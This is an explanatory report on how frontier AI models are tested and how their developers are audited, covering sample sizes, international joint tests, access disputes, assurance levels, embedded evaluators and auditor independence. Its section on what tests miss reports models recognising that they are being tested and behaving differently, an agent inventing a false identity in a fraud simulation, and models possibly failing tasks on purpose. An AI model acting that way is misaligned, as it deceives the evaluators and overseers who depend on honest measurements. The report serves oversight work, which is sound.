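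National AI institutes do much of the model testing. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which opened in 2023, has studied more than 30 frontier systems. According to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, it is the best-funded government-backed body of its kind. Its tests can show what a model can do, but checking whether the developer followed its own rules requires access to the company's records and staff.

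### From access to publication

The tester first needs the model, and in Britain and the United States developers provide it voluntarily. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reports that by August 2026 the White House had completed a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of American models before release.

Outside testers can have very different levels of access to a model. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) cites a standard under which a tester must at least be able to send the model any prompt, and should ideally be able to examine its internal workings. The tester also needs enough time and computing power, and control over the methods and how the results are presented. If Developer A handed over its model two days before launch, the tester might have time for only a few dozen attempts.

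The tester then chooses the tasks. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026), the first guidance document from the International Network (NAAIMES), advises testers to define exactly what they want to measure before they pick a test. It also suggests keeping some tasks private, so that models can't have seen them in training.

Testers usually have to adjust prompts and settings to get a model's best performance. If they do this on the tasks they use for the final score, they may find settings that work well only on those tasks. As a starting point, NAAIMES suggests using 70–80% of the tasks for adjustments and the rest for the score. With the 40 tasks in Developer A's standard, that would leave only 8 to 12 for the score, so it would be better to make the adjustments on a separate set of tasks.

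Next, the tester decides whether to switch off the model's safeguards. With safeguards on, Developer A's model might refuse every hacking task and score zero, which wouldn't show whether it could have completed them. Switching them off lets the tester measure what the model could do for a criminal who got around the safeguards or stole the model. Developer A's standard requires both tests, one to find out whether the model exceeds the 20% limit and the other to find out whether the safeguards work. NAAIMES tells testers to record which setting they used and why.

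The testers start with a few trial runs to catch bugs, then run the model several times on each task. They should keep complete logs and record the model version and settings so that someone else can check the score.

The developer usually sees the findings before the public does, which gives it a chance to fix problems. In 2025, the American institute found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. A developer can also point out the tester's mistakes, such as a setting that made the model perform badly, but it may press the tester to soften an embarrassing result. The Network's guidance describes a partial defence against this pressure called preregistration, in which testers agree on their experiments and draft the structure of their report before they receive the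 model. Anyone who compares the plan with the report can then see what changed.

Finally, the tester decides what to publish. Canada's institute argues in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* that readers need enough information to understand and trust a result. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the Canadian institute makes an exception for dangerous details, such as hacking datasets and ways around safeguards. A report on Developer A could therefore give the number of attempts, the success rate and the test conditions, but keep the tasks secret.

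### How many attempts a limit needs

UK AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones" to test whether a model can carry out a long attack. A full takeover requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A month later, it reported that a later saved version of the same model had completed the attack in 6 of 10.

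Ten attempts are too few to establish that the success rate doubled, though it seems to have. A 95% confidence interval is a range of true rates that are reasonably consistent with a result. With an exact method suited to small samples, the interval is 7% to 65% for the first version and 26% to 88% for the second. Any rate between 26% and 65% is in both intervals.

Two intervals can overlap even when there is a real difference, so it helps to compare the results directly. If both checkpoints had a true success rate of 45%, two sets of ten attempts would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The newer checkpoint also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed it before, so this is some further evidence of improvement. The newer checkpoint is probably better at hacking, but these numbers can't show by how much.

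The same problem affects a rule that sets a limit on the success rate. If Developer A's model had a true success rate of 30%, it would still score 20% or below in about 38% of ten-attempt tests. The table shows how many attempts the tester would need to reduce that risk to about 5%.

| True success rate | Attempts needed with a 20% limit |
|---|---|
| 30% | About 70 |
| 25% | About 225 |
| 22% | About 1,200 |

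The 400 attempts in Developer A's standard are therefore enough to catch a model with a true rate of 25%, but not one that is barely over the limit.

The standard could instead require safeguards unless the test shows with 95% confidence that the true success rate is below 20%. Developer A would then need 66 or fewer successes in 400 attempts (16.5%). Ten failures in ten attempts wouldn't be enough, because a model with a true rate of 20% would produce that result about 11% of the time, so a test with no successes would need at least 14 attempts.

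Under this version, a model with a true rate of 18% would need safeguards about three times in four, even though it is under the limit. I still think this is the better rule for severe risks. Under the original rule, a developer whose model is slightly over the limit benefits from a small, noisy test, whereas under this one it has a reason to pay for a larger test.

A perfect safety record can also be misleading. If Developer A's model failed in all 100 attempts, its true success rate could still be about 3%, because a model with that rate has about a 5% chance of failing 100 times in a row. At that rate, an attacker who made 10,000 attempts could expect around 300 successes. Testers would need about 3,000 attempts without a success to rule out a rate above 0.1%.

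Large samples require a lot of computation when each attempt is long. According to The Decoder, UK AISI allowed Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) per attempt, so 225 attempts could use 22.5 billion. Instead of running more attempts, testers can learn more from each one by counting the steps completed as well as full takeovers. Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

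Another option is to require safeguards after a model fully takes over a network once. A model with a true success rate of 30% would succeed at least once in ten attempts about 97% of the time. Ten attempts wouldn't measure the rate precisely, but governments may not need a precise rate to decide that a model capable of taking over a network should have safeguards.

All these calculations assume that each attempt is independent. Developer A's test has only 40 tasks, and a model may always solve some of them and never solve others. If this were true of every task, repeating each one ten times would add no information about how the model would do on new tasks. A score of 20% would then have an interval of roughly 9% to 36%, instead of 16% to 24%. Beyond a certain point, adding tasks is more useful than repeating the existing ones.

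### The International Network's joint tests

The Network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China isn't a member. The Network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, members changed the name after a meeting in San Diego, and the United Kingdom became the coordinator.

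Adan and colleagues examined the three joint tests that the Network had published by November 2026.

| Joint test | Models | Subject | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Testing methods | The lead institutes: the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore |
| Languages, June 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Safeguards in ten languages | Singapore, with separate tests by Australia and Japan |
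| Agents, July 2025 | Unnamed models | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages, plus hacking | Singapore, France and South Korea for fraud and leaks; the United Kingdom, the EU and Australia for hacking |

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran its pilot to test its members' methods and didn't aim to produce new safety results.

The second exercise tested whether safeguards work outside English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes it in detail. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts on subjects such as violent crime, privacy and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). Singapore ran the prompts in every language. Australia repeated the test in Mandarin, and Japan in Japanese, to check whether a different computing setup affected the results.

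Native speakers then reviewed the answers. Safeguards were generally a little weaker in languages other than English, although results stayed within about 10–15% of the English ones. Most results came from a single run, so small differences between languages may be due to chance. A government that relied only on English tests could still miss weaknesses that affect its own citizens.

In the third exercise, members tested AI agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the work of two groups. One used simulated tools to see whether agents would commit fraud or leak private data. The other gave two models hacking tasks from two public collections, Cybench and Intercode. The United Kingdom, the EU and Australia agreed on a baseline of ten attempts per task, then each changed different settings, such as the available tools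 or the randomness of the model's answers.

The choice of tasks mattered more than any of these settings. In one baseline, a model succeeded in 67.5% of attempts on Intercode but 10.5% on Cybench, which is much harder. If safeguards were required above a 20% success rate, the model would need them based on its Intercode result but not its Cybench result.

Making more than five attempts per task did little to reduce the uncertainty. This is consistent with the calculations for "The Last Ones", because five attempts at each of the 40 Cybench tasks add up to 200, while UK AISI made ten attempts, all at one simulation.

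The exercise also revealed faults in the tests. In about half of the Intercode attempts that Seah and colleagues checked, the agent tried to open a file that was missing, damaged or in the wrong format. Some failures may therefore have come from a broken test rather than a lack of skill. For the fraud and data leak tasks, members used AI models to judge the agents' behaviour, and these judges disagreed with human reviewers in 15–41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language. The judges were usually more lenient than the humans and were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

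Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks and reviewed answers in Kiswahili, but there is no record of it running a model in any exercise. There is no record of Canada running one either, and it is a much richer country, so money may not be the reason. The records don't show whether either country chose its role. The reports on the two 2025 exercises don't list the United States among the participants.

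This could limit the Network's ability to check developers' claims, because a member that has only translated tasks and reviewed answers may not be able to repeat a suspicious test. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) explains that the joint exercises aimed to improve methods rather than rank models. None of the three exercises checked a developer's claim about an unreleased model.

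The Network's July 2026 guidance has a similar gap. It covers automated tests that use existing tasks, mostly to measure capability, and includes advice on settings, scoring, logs and common errors. It excludes tests of safeguards and tests of agents, such as Developer A's test of autonomous hacking. It refers testers to other guidance on agents, and many of its general practices still apply. Members plan to give particular attention to agents next, but for now an international body would have to write its own rules for the two tests it needs most.

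### The dispute over access

UK AISI had a working arrangement with the main developers until September 2026, when its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute hadn't received Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had reviewed them (CNA, *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

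Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A US official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. Anthropic said Mythos 5.1 was available only to some American organisations. Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν* adds that the company was working with the US government to extend access to others, including foreign partners.

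The American concern is understandable, because a model that can find unknown software flaws could help whoever gets it first. But other countries have systems to secure too, and British testers could find a problem that American testers missed.

In his letter to the committee, written before Politico's report, de Zoete said that the institute still had early access to some of the world's most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. But the institute can learn little about one company's model by testing another's. If Developer A withheld its model, the institute's good relations with other developers wouldn't help anyone check Developer A's claim.

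On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes the change to lobbying by the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The reversal allows American developers to share models with Britain but doesn't require them to.

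A request from the US government was apparently enough to interrupt the access of a close ally with a large and experienced testing team. An international body would be in a weaker position, since its members might include countries that Washington trusts much less. Even a contract with Developer A might not protect the body, because the company's home state could forbid it to honour the contract.

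The body could reduce this risk by negotiating with home states before a dispute arises. For example, a home state could agree to finish its own review within 14 days, after which the developer could share the model. If the state still refused to let the developer share it, the state's institute could run the body's tasks and send back the logs. This would be better than no test, but the body would depend on a government with an interest in the developer's success. At a minimum, the body should publish a list of the models it could not test, so that nobody assumes it approved them.

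### What a test can miss

Some models detect that they are being tested and may then behave differently. In the Network's fraud tests, Seah and colleagues found at least seven English-language cases in which an agent seemed to detect that it was in a simulation. In one, the agent created a false identity and described the task as an exercise.

Testers can make tasks more realistic and search the logs for comments like this. However, NAAIMES warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and that measuring this is an open research problem. If testers can examine a model's internals, they can also try to suppress the activity associated with recognising a test. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and found that misbehaviour increased somewhat.

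In hacking tests, this problem mostly makes failures less reliable as evidence. A model could deliberately fail a task it is able to complete, but it can't complete a 32-step attack that is beyond its ability unless it exploits a fault in the test. Three successes in ten attempts are therefore good evidence that Mythos Preview could take over that network, while ten failures would have been much weaker evidence that it couldn't.

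UK AISI describes its simulations as small, undefended networks that the attacker has already entered, so they don't show whether the model could take over a real company's network. A real company might have staff watching for intruders, and the model would first have to get in. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* notes the sceptics' argument that the release of GPT-5.5 caused no catastrophe, even though it performs about as well as Mythos Preview on several hacking tests.

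The tests could also understate the danger. Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached the 100-million-token limit, and a well-funded attacker could give it more tokens. UK AISI addresses part of the problem by stating the conditions of its tests, so that readers don't mistake a simulation for a real company. Testers could go further by adding defenders to the simulations and comparing the results with actual attacks. They would still find it hard to turn a score into a probability of serious harm.

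The tested version may also differ from the one on sale. Developer A could submit a model in March, keep training it and release a more capable version in April. UK AISI notes that its estimates can change considerably with later versions of the same model, even without a new model release. The tester should therefore record the digital fingerprint of the version it receives.

A fingerprint doesn't help if the company runs the model on its own computers and misreports which version the tester is using. The tester may also get a weaker model by accident, perhaps because of a software bug or a cheaper way of running it. NAAIMES recommends comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating large differences. This could reveal an accident, but not a developer that gives the tester a weakened model and publishes similarly weak scores.

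To check for that, the tester could open an ordinary customer account after launch and repeat some harmless programming tasks from the original test. The public model's safeguards should have little effect on these tasks. If the public model did much better than the one Developer A submitted, the tester would have good reason to demand an explanation and a new hacking test.

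## Auditing the company

An auditor with access to Developer A's records and staff may be able to find out whether managers read the results of a hacking test before they approved the launch, and whether engineers were already using a stronger, untested model. Even a perfect hacking test wouldn't show either of these things.

### What a model test leaves out

Suppose Developer A's safety framework requires a named executive to review the hacking test results before any release. An auditor can compare the date of the results with the date of her approval and ask her what she read. If she approved the release two days before the test finished, the company broke its own rule, even if the model later proved harmless.

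The auditor can also find out how the company decided to release the model. For example, the staff who ran the test may have asked for a delay, or the sales team may have already promised customers a date. Brundage and colleagues recommend reading release checklists and records of decisions, then interviewing people in several departments, because the company may not follow its written process.

Security matters because a thief who copies the model's weights can run it without any safeguards. Developer A could pass every test of its safeguards and still store the weights on a poorly protected server. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier companies have already had AI research stolen.

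Developers also have models that customers never see, including research versions, previews for partners, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor who examined only the best-known model could report on it accurately and still give a false picture of the company. An accurate report can also become misleading if the developer loosens a filter or gives the model a new tool a week after the audit.

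### Four levels of assurance

Audits differ greatly in depth, and readers of an audit report need to know how much the auditor took on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this clear.

| Level | Time | Access | What the auditor can find | What the auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, some internal documents, a few key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment |
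| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some access to model internals, samples of logs, computing records, interviews across the company | Sloppy practice, selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the samples, long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, the right to examine any decision | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
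| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several independent teams, records that reveal tampering, inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At AAL-1, an auditor could rerun Developer A's hacking test, but would have to accept the company's word that it ran the original test only once. At AAL-2, the auditor could look for discarded runs in a sample of the logs. Checking that Developer A has listed all its models probably requires AAL-3, because the auditor has to account for all of the company's computing power.

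Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit would cost $300,000–600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at the two highest levels, though these figures are very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if serious investment began soon.

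AAL-4 is meant to be good enough for a treaty between rivals such as the United States and China, but an international body that waited for it would check nothing in the meantime. AAL-2 is a sensible place to start, as long as the auditor states in the report that it assumed the company wasn't actively lying.

Even a thorough audit goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors examine once or twice a year the things that change slowly, such as who can stop a release. New releases and serious incidents would trigger extra reviews, and software would monitor settings that change from day to day. An audit conclusion would lapse once the facts behind it changed.

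### Reviews of compliance with a safety framework

A cheaper option is to ask only whether a company follows its own safety framework. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood and colleagues, 2025) argues that such reviews can make companies more likely to comply and can reassure outsiders. They also cost money, may expose secrets and can damage a company's reputation. The paper breaks the design of a review into six questions, and offers a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive approach to each:

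- Who conducts the review?
- What information can the reviewer use?
- How does the reviewer assess compliance?
- What do outsiders learn about the result?
- How do the findings affect the development and release of models?
- When does the review take place?

Different answers to these six questions could produce very different reviews of Developer A. In a light review, an accounting firm might read the framework and release documents once a year, decide whether the company complied, and announce only that a review had taken place. In a demanding one, AI and security specialists might examine the logs and interview staff before every major release, grade compliance with each rule, and publish a summary. Developer A would then have to fix any serious failure before launch. The company could advertise either one as an "independent compliance review", so an international body should ask for all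 six answers along with the result.

The value of such a review depends on the framework. If the framework sets a vague threshold, such as "significant help to attackers", a reviewer can confirm little more than that managers met to discuss it. The body could avoid this by having reviewers also check compliance with the shared standard.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with continuing access inside a developer. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on all frontier companies to give such assessors "ongoing, employee-like access". According to Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*, he wanted them to check that companies keep their safety commitments, report incidents and assess whether models behave as intended. Sam Altman promised similar access at OpenAI.

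Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, on 18 September. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that evaluators will be able to watch models during training, follow release decisions and speak directly to employees. The company also admits that nobody has yet set standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it. The deal isn't exclusive, and ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic planned to name other evaluators within weeks.

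OpenAI announced a pilot with four organisations on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* sets out their tasks:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will assess alignment (whether a model does what its developer intends) and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error.
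- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings.

Goodfire's task sounds more like a service to the developer than an audit. Apollo Research's is closer to an audit. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI and look at training, testing and internal use. The length fits AAL-2, but the team is studying one kind of risk and won't report on the company as a whole.

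OpenAI also keeps a good deal of control. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases the company approves each member of the assessment team. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and it chooses which employees Apollo may speak to. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October.

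In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out another gap in the assessors' access. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list.

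In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilot and considers the partners credible, but concludes that the pilot doesn't meet Altman's promise of employee-level access. This seems right, because the evaluators need approval for each employee they want to question, and few employees face that restriction.

Access is also of little use without enough time. Mother Jones reports that the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had two days on site at first and six in total. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'.

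### Five minimum conditions

On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Some of them work for evaluators, including Transluce and METR, so they have an interest in wider access. The letter's five conditions are still useful, and the table compares them with the two arrangements as the companies and the press have described them.

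| Condition | Anthropic and Accenture | OpenAI's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators control what they write, have no other significant business with the developer and receive no payment that depends on their findings | Not met, because the two companies are also commercial partners | Partly met, since METR takes no money from AI companies, but OpenAI can approve team members |
| Several organisations with different expertise take part | Not met by the first deal alone, though Anthropic promised more evaluators | Largely met, with four organisations |
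| Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, with limited redactions | Unsettled | Partly met, since Apollo can explain the limits of its work, but OpenAI can withhold information |
| Evaluators have protection from retaliation, including secure funding | Not shown, and Anthropic pays Accenture directly | Partly met, since METR doesn't need OpenAI's money but does need its permission |
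| Access matches that of highly privileged employees | Promised in general terms | Not met |

Neither arrangement meets all five. Anthropic promises its evaluator better access, but that evaluator is less independent than the ones OpenAI has picked. OpenAI restricts what its evaluators can do. An international body would want both independence and access, because even an independent evaluator can report little without seeing the logs.

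Apollo's right to explain its limits is probably the easiest term to copy. If Developer A refused to show its auditor the records of four test runs, the auditor could at least report the refusal publicly. Brundage and colleagues go further, saying auditors should draw a negative conclusion when a company withholds evidence without a good reason, as financial auditors already can. Otherwise, a company with bad results would benefit from hiding them.

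### The White House Accord

Donald Trump, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is now the US government's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the event but didn't sign (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*).

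Each company promises four layers of oversight. It monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised hacking, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator then assesses the same controls, and an independent committee of the board receives both sets of findings. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not name a common auditor or a single testing method. A company could therefore keep its promise by hiring either a specialist for a year or a consultant for two weeks.

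CNA reports that at their meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire auditors by 31 December 2026. They also agreed that by then each should have an internal team and announce how it will put its controls in place. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards, and it will aim to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

An auditor who started work on 31 December would have one month before that first meeting, which is enough for a quick audit at AAL-1 but not for one at AAL-2. The auditor would also be assessing controls against standards that the company might not finish until the end of that month. The first board reviews are therefore unlikely to reveal much, but later ones should be more informative if the companies keep the same auditors and give them proper access.

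### When the audited company pays

According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic is paying Accenture directly, although it says the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) also announced a joint business group with Accenture, built around the Claude models, and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use them. A harsh report on Claude's safety could therefore hurt Accenture's sales.

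Financial auditors have had conflicts of interest because the companies they audit pay them. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million from other work for it. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts. The United States then banned auditors from selling many other services to companies they audit, but still let those companies pay for the audits.

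Refusing payment from developers reduces the pressure on evaluators but doesn't remove it. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes METR admitting that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it a reason to stay on cordial terms with developers. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, also question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

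Developers can also give evaluators too little time. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, five business days with its Astra model, but SecureBio got four. The voluntary standard SecureBio follows says evaluators often need at least 20. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and disclosed the shortfall, but it couldn't make OpenAI wait.

### The Gujarat experiment

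The best evidence on who should pay auditors comes from pollution control. In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, certain factories had to choose and pay a private auditor to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator to test what would happen if factories didn't choose or pay their auditors.

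The experiment covered 473 factories. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. In the new system, each factory received an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee. Independent engineers also made back-checks, returning to a random sample of factories to repeat the auditor's measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more for accurate readings.

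Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust). Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which suggests that auditors wrote down numbers that would let the client pass.

Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were more honest when the factory wasn't choosing and paying them. Factories in the new system also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, a modest change compared with the differences between factories. The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts.

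The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment would achieve without the back-checks, or the back-checks without random assignment. An international body that copied only the cheapest part might get much less of the benefit.

Some of it would transfer well. Developers could pay into a central fund that pays auditors a fixed fee whatever they find. By Brundage and colleagues' estimates, ten audits at AAL-2 might cost a little over $10 million a year. Anthropic and Accenture together expect to invest at least $400 million a year in evaluation capacity, so money shouldn't be the obstacle.

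Random assignment would be harder because there are only a few frontier developers and not many organisations can audit them. Some of those organisations have commercial ties to a developer, and others specialise in one risk. The body might have three suitable candidates for Developer A's hacking audit and choose one by lot. Even that would stop Developer A from picking the one with a reputation for being the most lenient.

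The larger difference is that the law required the Gujarat factories to be audited, and the regulator could punish them for pollution. Most audits of frontier developers are voluntary, although Illinois's new law includes an audit requirement. In a voluntary scheme, Developer A could leave if it drew a strict auditor. Before assigning auditors, the body should therefore ask developers to commit to the scheme for several years.

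### What insiders can prove

If Developer A hid four of its five test runs from the auditor, the auditor might learn about them only from an engineer at the company.

Her statement wouldn't prove much by itself, because she might have misunderstood what she saw or might hold a grudge against her manager. But if she gave the dates of the runs and named the computers used, the auditor could ask for the logs. Matching logs would prove her claim without the auditor having to take her word for it. If the logs for those dates had disappeared, Developer A would have to explain why.

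A body that asked only for the logs from those dates might reveal its source, since perhaps six people knew about the runs. It could instead include the dates in a larger request that looks like a routine sample. It should also keep the source's name from the auditor unless the auditor needs it.

The law protects some insiders, but mostly when they report to national authorities. California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing employees who work on safety risks for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. The reports can go to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal reporting channel. The EU's whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Neither law names an international body as a protected recipient. American trade secrets law has a similar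 gap, because it protects whistleblowers who report confidentially to American officials or to lawyers.

An engineer who contacted an international body directly could therefore lose her job or face a lawsuit. The body should ask home states to add it to their lists of protected recipients. Until those states do, it should warn insiders of the risk before they send any documents and tell them which national authority can legally receive a report.

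Embedded evaluators don't yet offer employees a safe alternative for raising concerns. NPR reports that if an OpenAI employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. The company may want this rule to protect its secrets, but it would also discourage employees from raising concerns about the company. An audit contract should let any employee speak to the auditor privately and require the auditor to protect legitimate secrets.

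Brundage and colleagues also suggest paying bounties at AAL-4 to people who reveal hidden computing power or theft. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the money it collects in large cases. Bounties could encourage employees to come forward despite the risk to their careers, but the body would need staff to handle the false reports that rewards attract.

A lack of complaints through a whistleblower channel is weak evidence of good behaviour, because employees may not know about the channel or may be afraid to use it. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements under which they could lose their shares in the company if they criticised it. An auditor should read a developer's employment and exit contracts before taking any reassurance from a lack of complaints.

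### Accredit, appoint or re-check

An international body could accredit auditors by publishing a list of those who meet its standards on skill and independence. It could start without any developer's consent. Brundage and colleagues recommend an accreditation programme, along with a non-profit that inspects auditors and can revoke their accreditation. Their model is the American board that has overseen financial auditors since the Enron scandal. But if developers still choose their auditor from the list and pay the fee, every auditor on it has a reason to be known as easy to work with.

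Appointing auditors would deal with that problem more directly, as the Gujarat experiment suggests. But it would need much more cooperation, because Developer A would have to admit people it hadn't chosen, and its home state would have to let foreign experts see sensitive technology. Home states could keep the right to reject candidates on security grounds. The body could limit the number of rejections and publish them, to stop states from blocking every strict auditor.

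The body could also re-check a sample of the auditor's work without changing how the auditor is chosen. Suppose an auditor approves 20 of Developer A's claims, and five of them are false. If the body re-checks four claims at random, it has about a 72% chance of finding at least one of the false ones. If only one claim is false, the chance falls to 20%. Re-checking is therefore better at catching an auditor who is regularly lenient than at catching a single false claim.

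The international body can easily repeat some audit work, such as scoring a set of test logs, and should get the same result months later. Interviews are harder to repeat because employees may have learned which answers cause trouble. To check an interview, the body would need the auditor's original notes, but confidentiality terms in the audit contract could prevent it from seeing them.

For this reason, accreditation and re-checking would work best together. The body could accredit only auditors whose contracts let it inspect their notes and evidence, and remove those whose work repeatedly failed the re-checks. This would require only a small technical staff and no treaty. Developer A could still hire an auditor who isn't on the list, but governments and large customers could refuse to accept the report. The body could appoint auditors itself later, starting with the highest-risk audits,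 if enough developers agreed or their home states required it.

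## Verifying computing and model records without exposing secrets

Re-checking an auditor's work can show that Developer A's list of models is accurate, but not that it is complete. If a small team trained another model and told nobody, documents and interviews might not mention it. The computing used for training is harder to conceal, because a frontier model occupies thousands of machines for months.

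AI chips are processors that specialise in the arithmetic AI models need. A data centre is a building that houses these chips, sometimes tens of thousands of them, and supplies their power and cooling. Training sets a model's weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model.

A checker who could read everything on Developer A's computers could therefore steal its main product. It is reasonable for the company to refuse such access and for the checker to reject the company's own summary. Researchers are working on ways for a checker to confirm a few facts about the computing while seeing almost nothing else.

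### Four things to establish

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, break the problem into four parts. For Developer A, the checker would have to establish that:

- the computing work it declared happened as described;
- the declared models, data and code meet the rules;
- its known data centres did no other large-scale work;
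- it has no large data centres that nobody knows about.

A company that wanted to cheat would exploit whichever of the four parts the checker was worst at, so checking three well doesn't make up for neglecting the fourth. "Large-scale" here means work that occupies thousands of AI chips for several months.

The paper describes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four parts.

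| Layer | What it could prove | Cooperation it needs | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Which code, data and model a chip used | Chip makers must build the features in and let others inspect the designs | Basic versions exist, but capable attackers could probably break them |
| Network taps | That the data passing between chips fits the declared work | Access to the cabling, and devices that both sides have inspected | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
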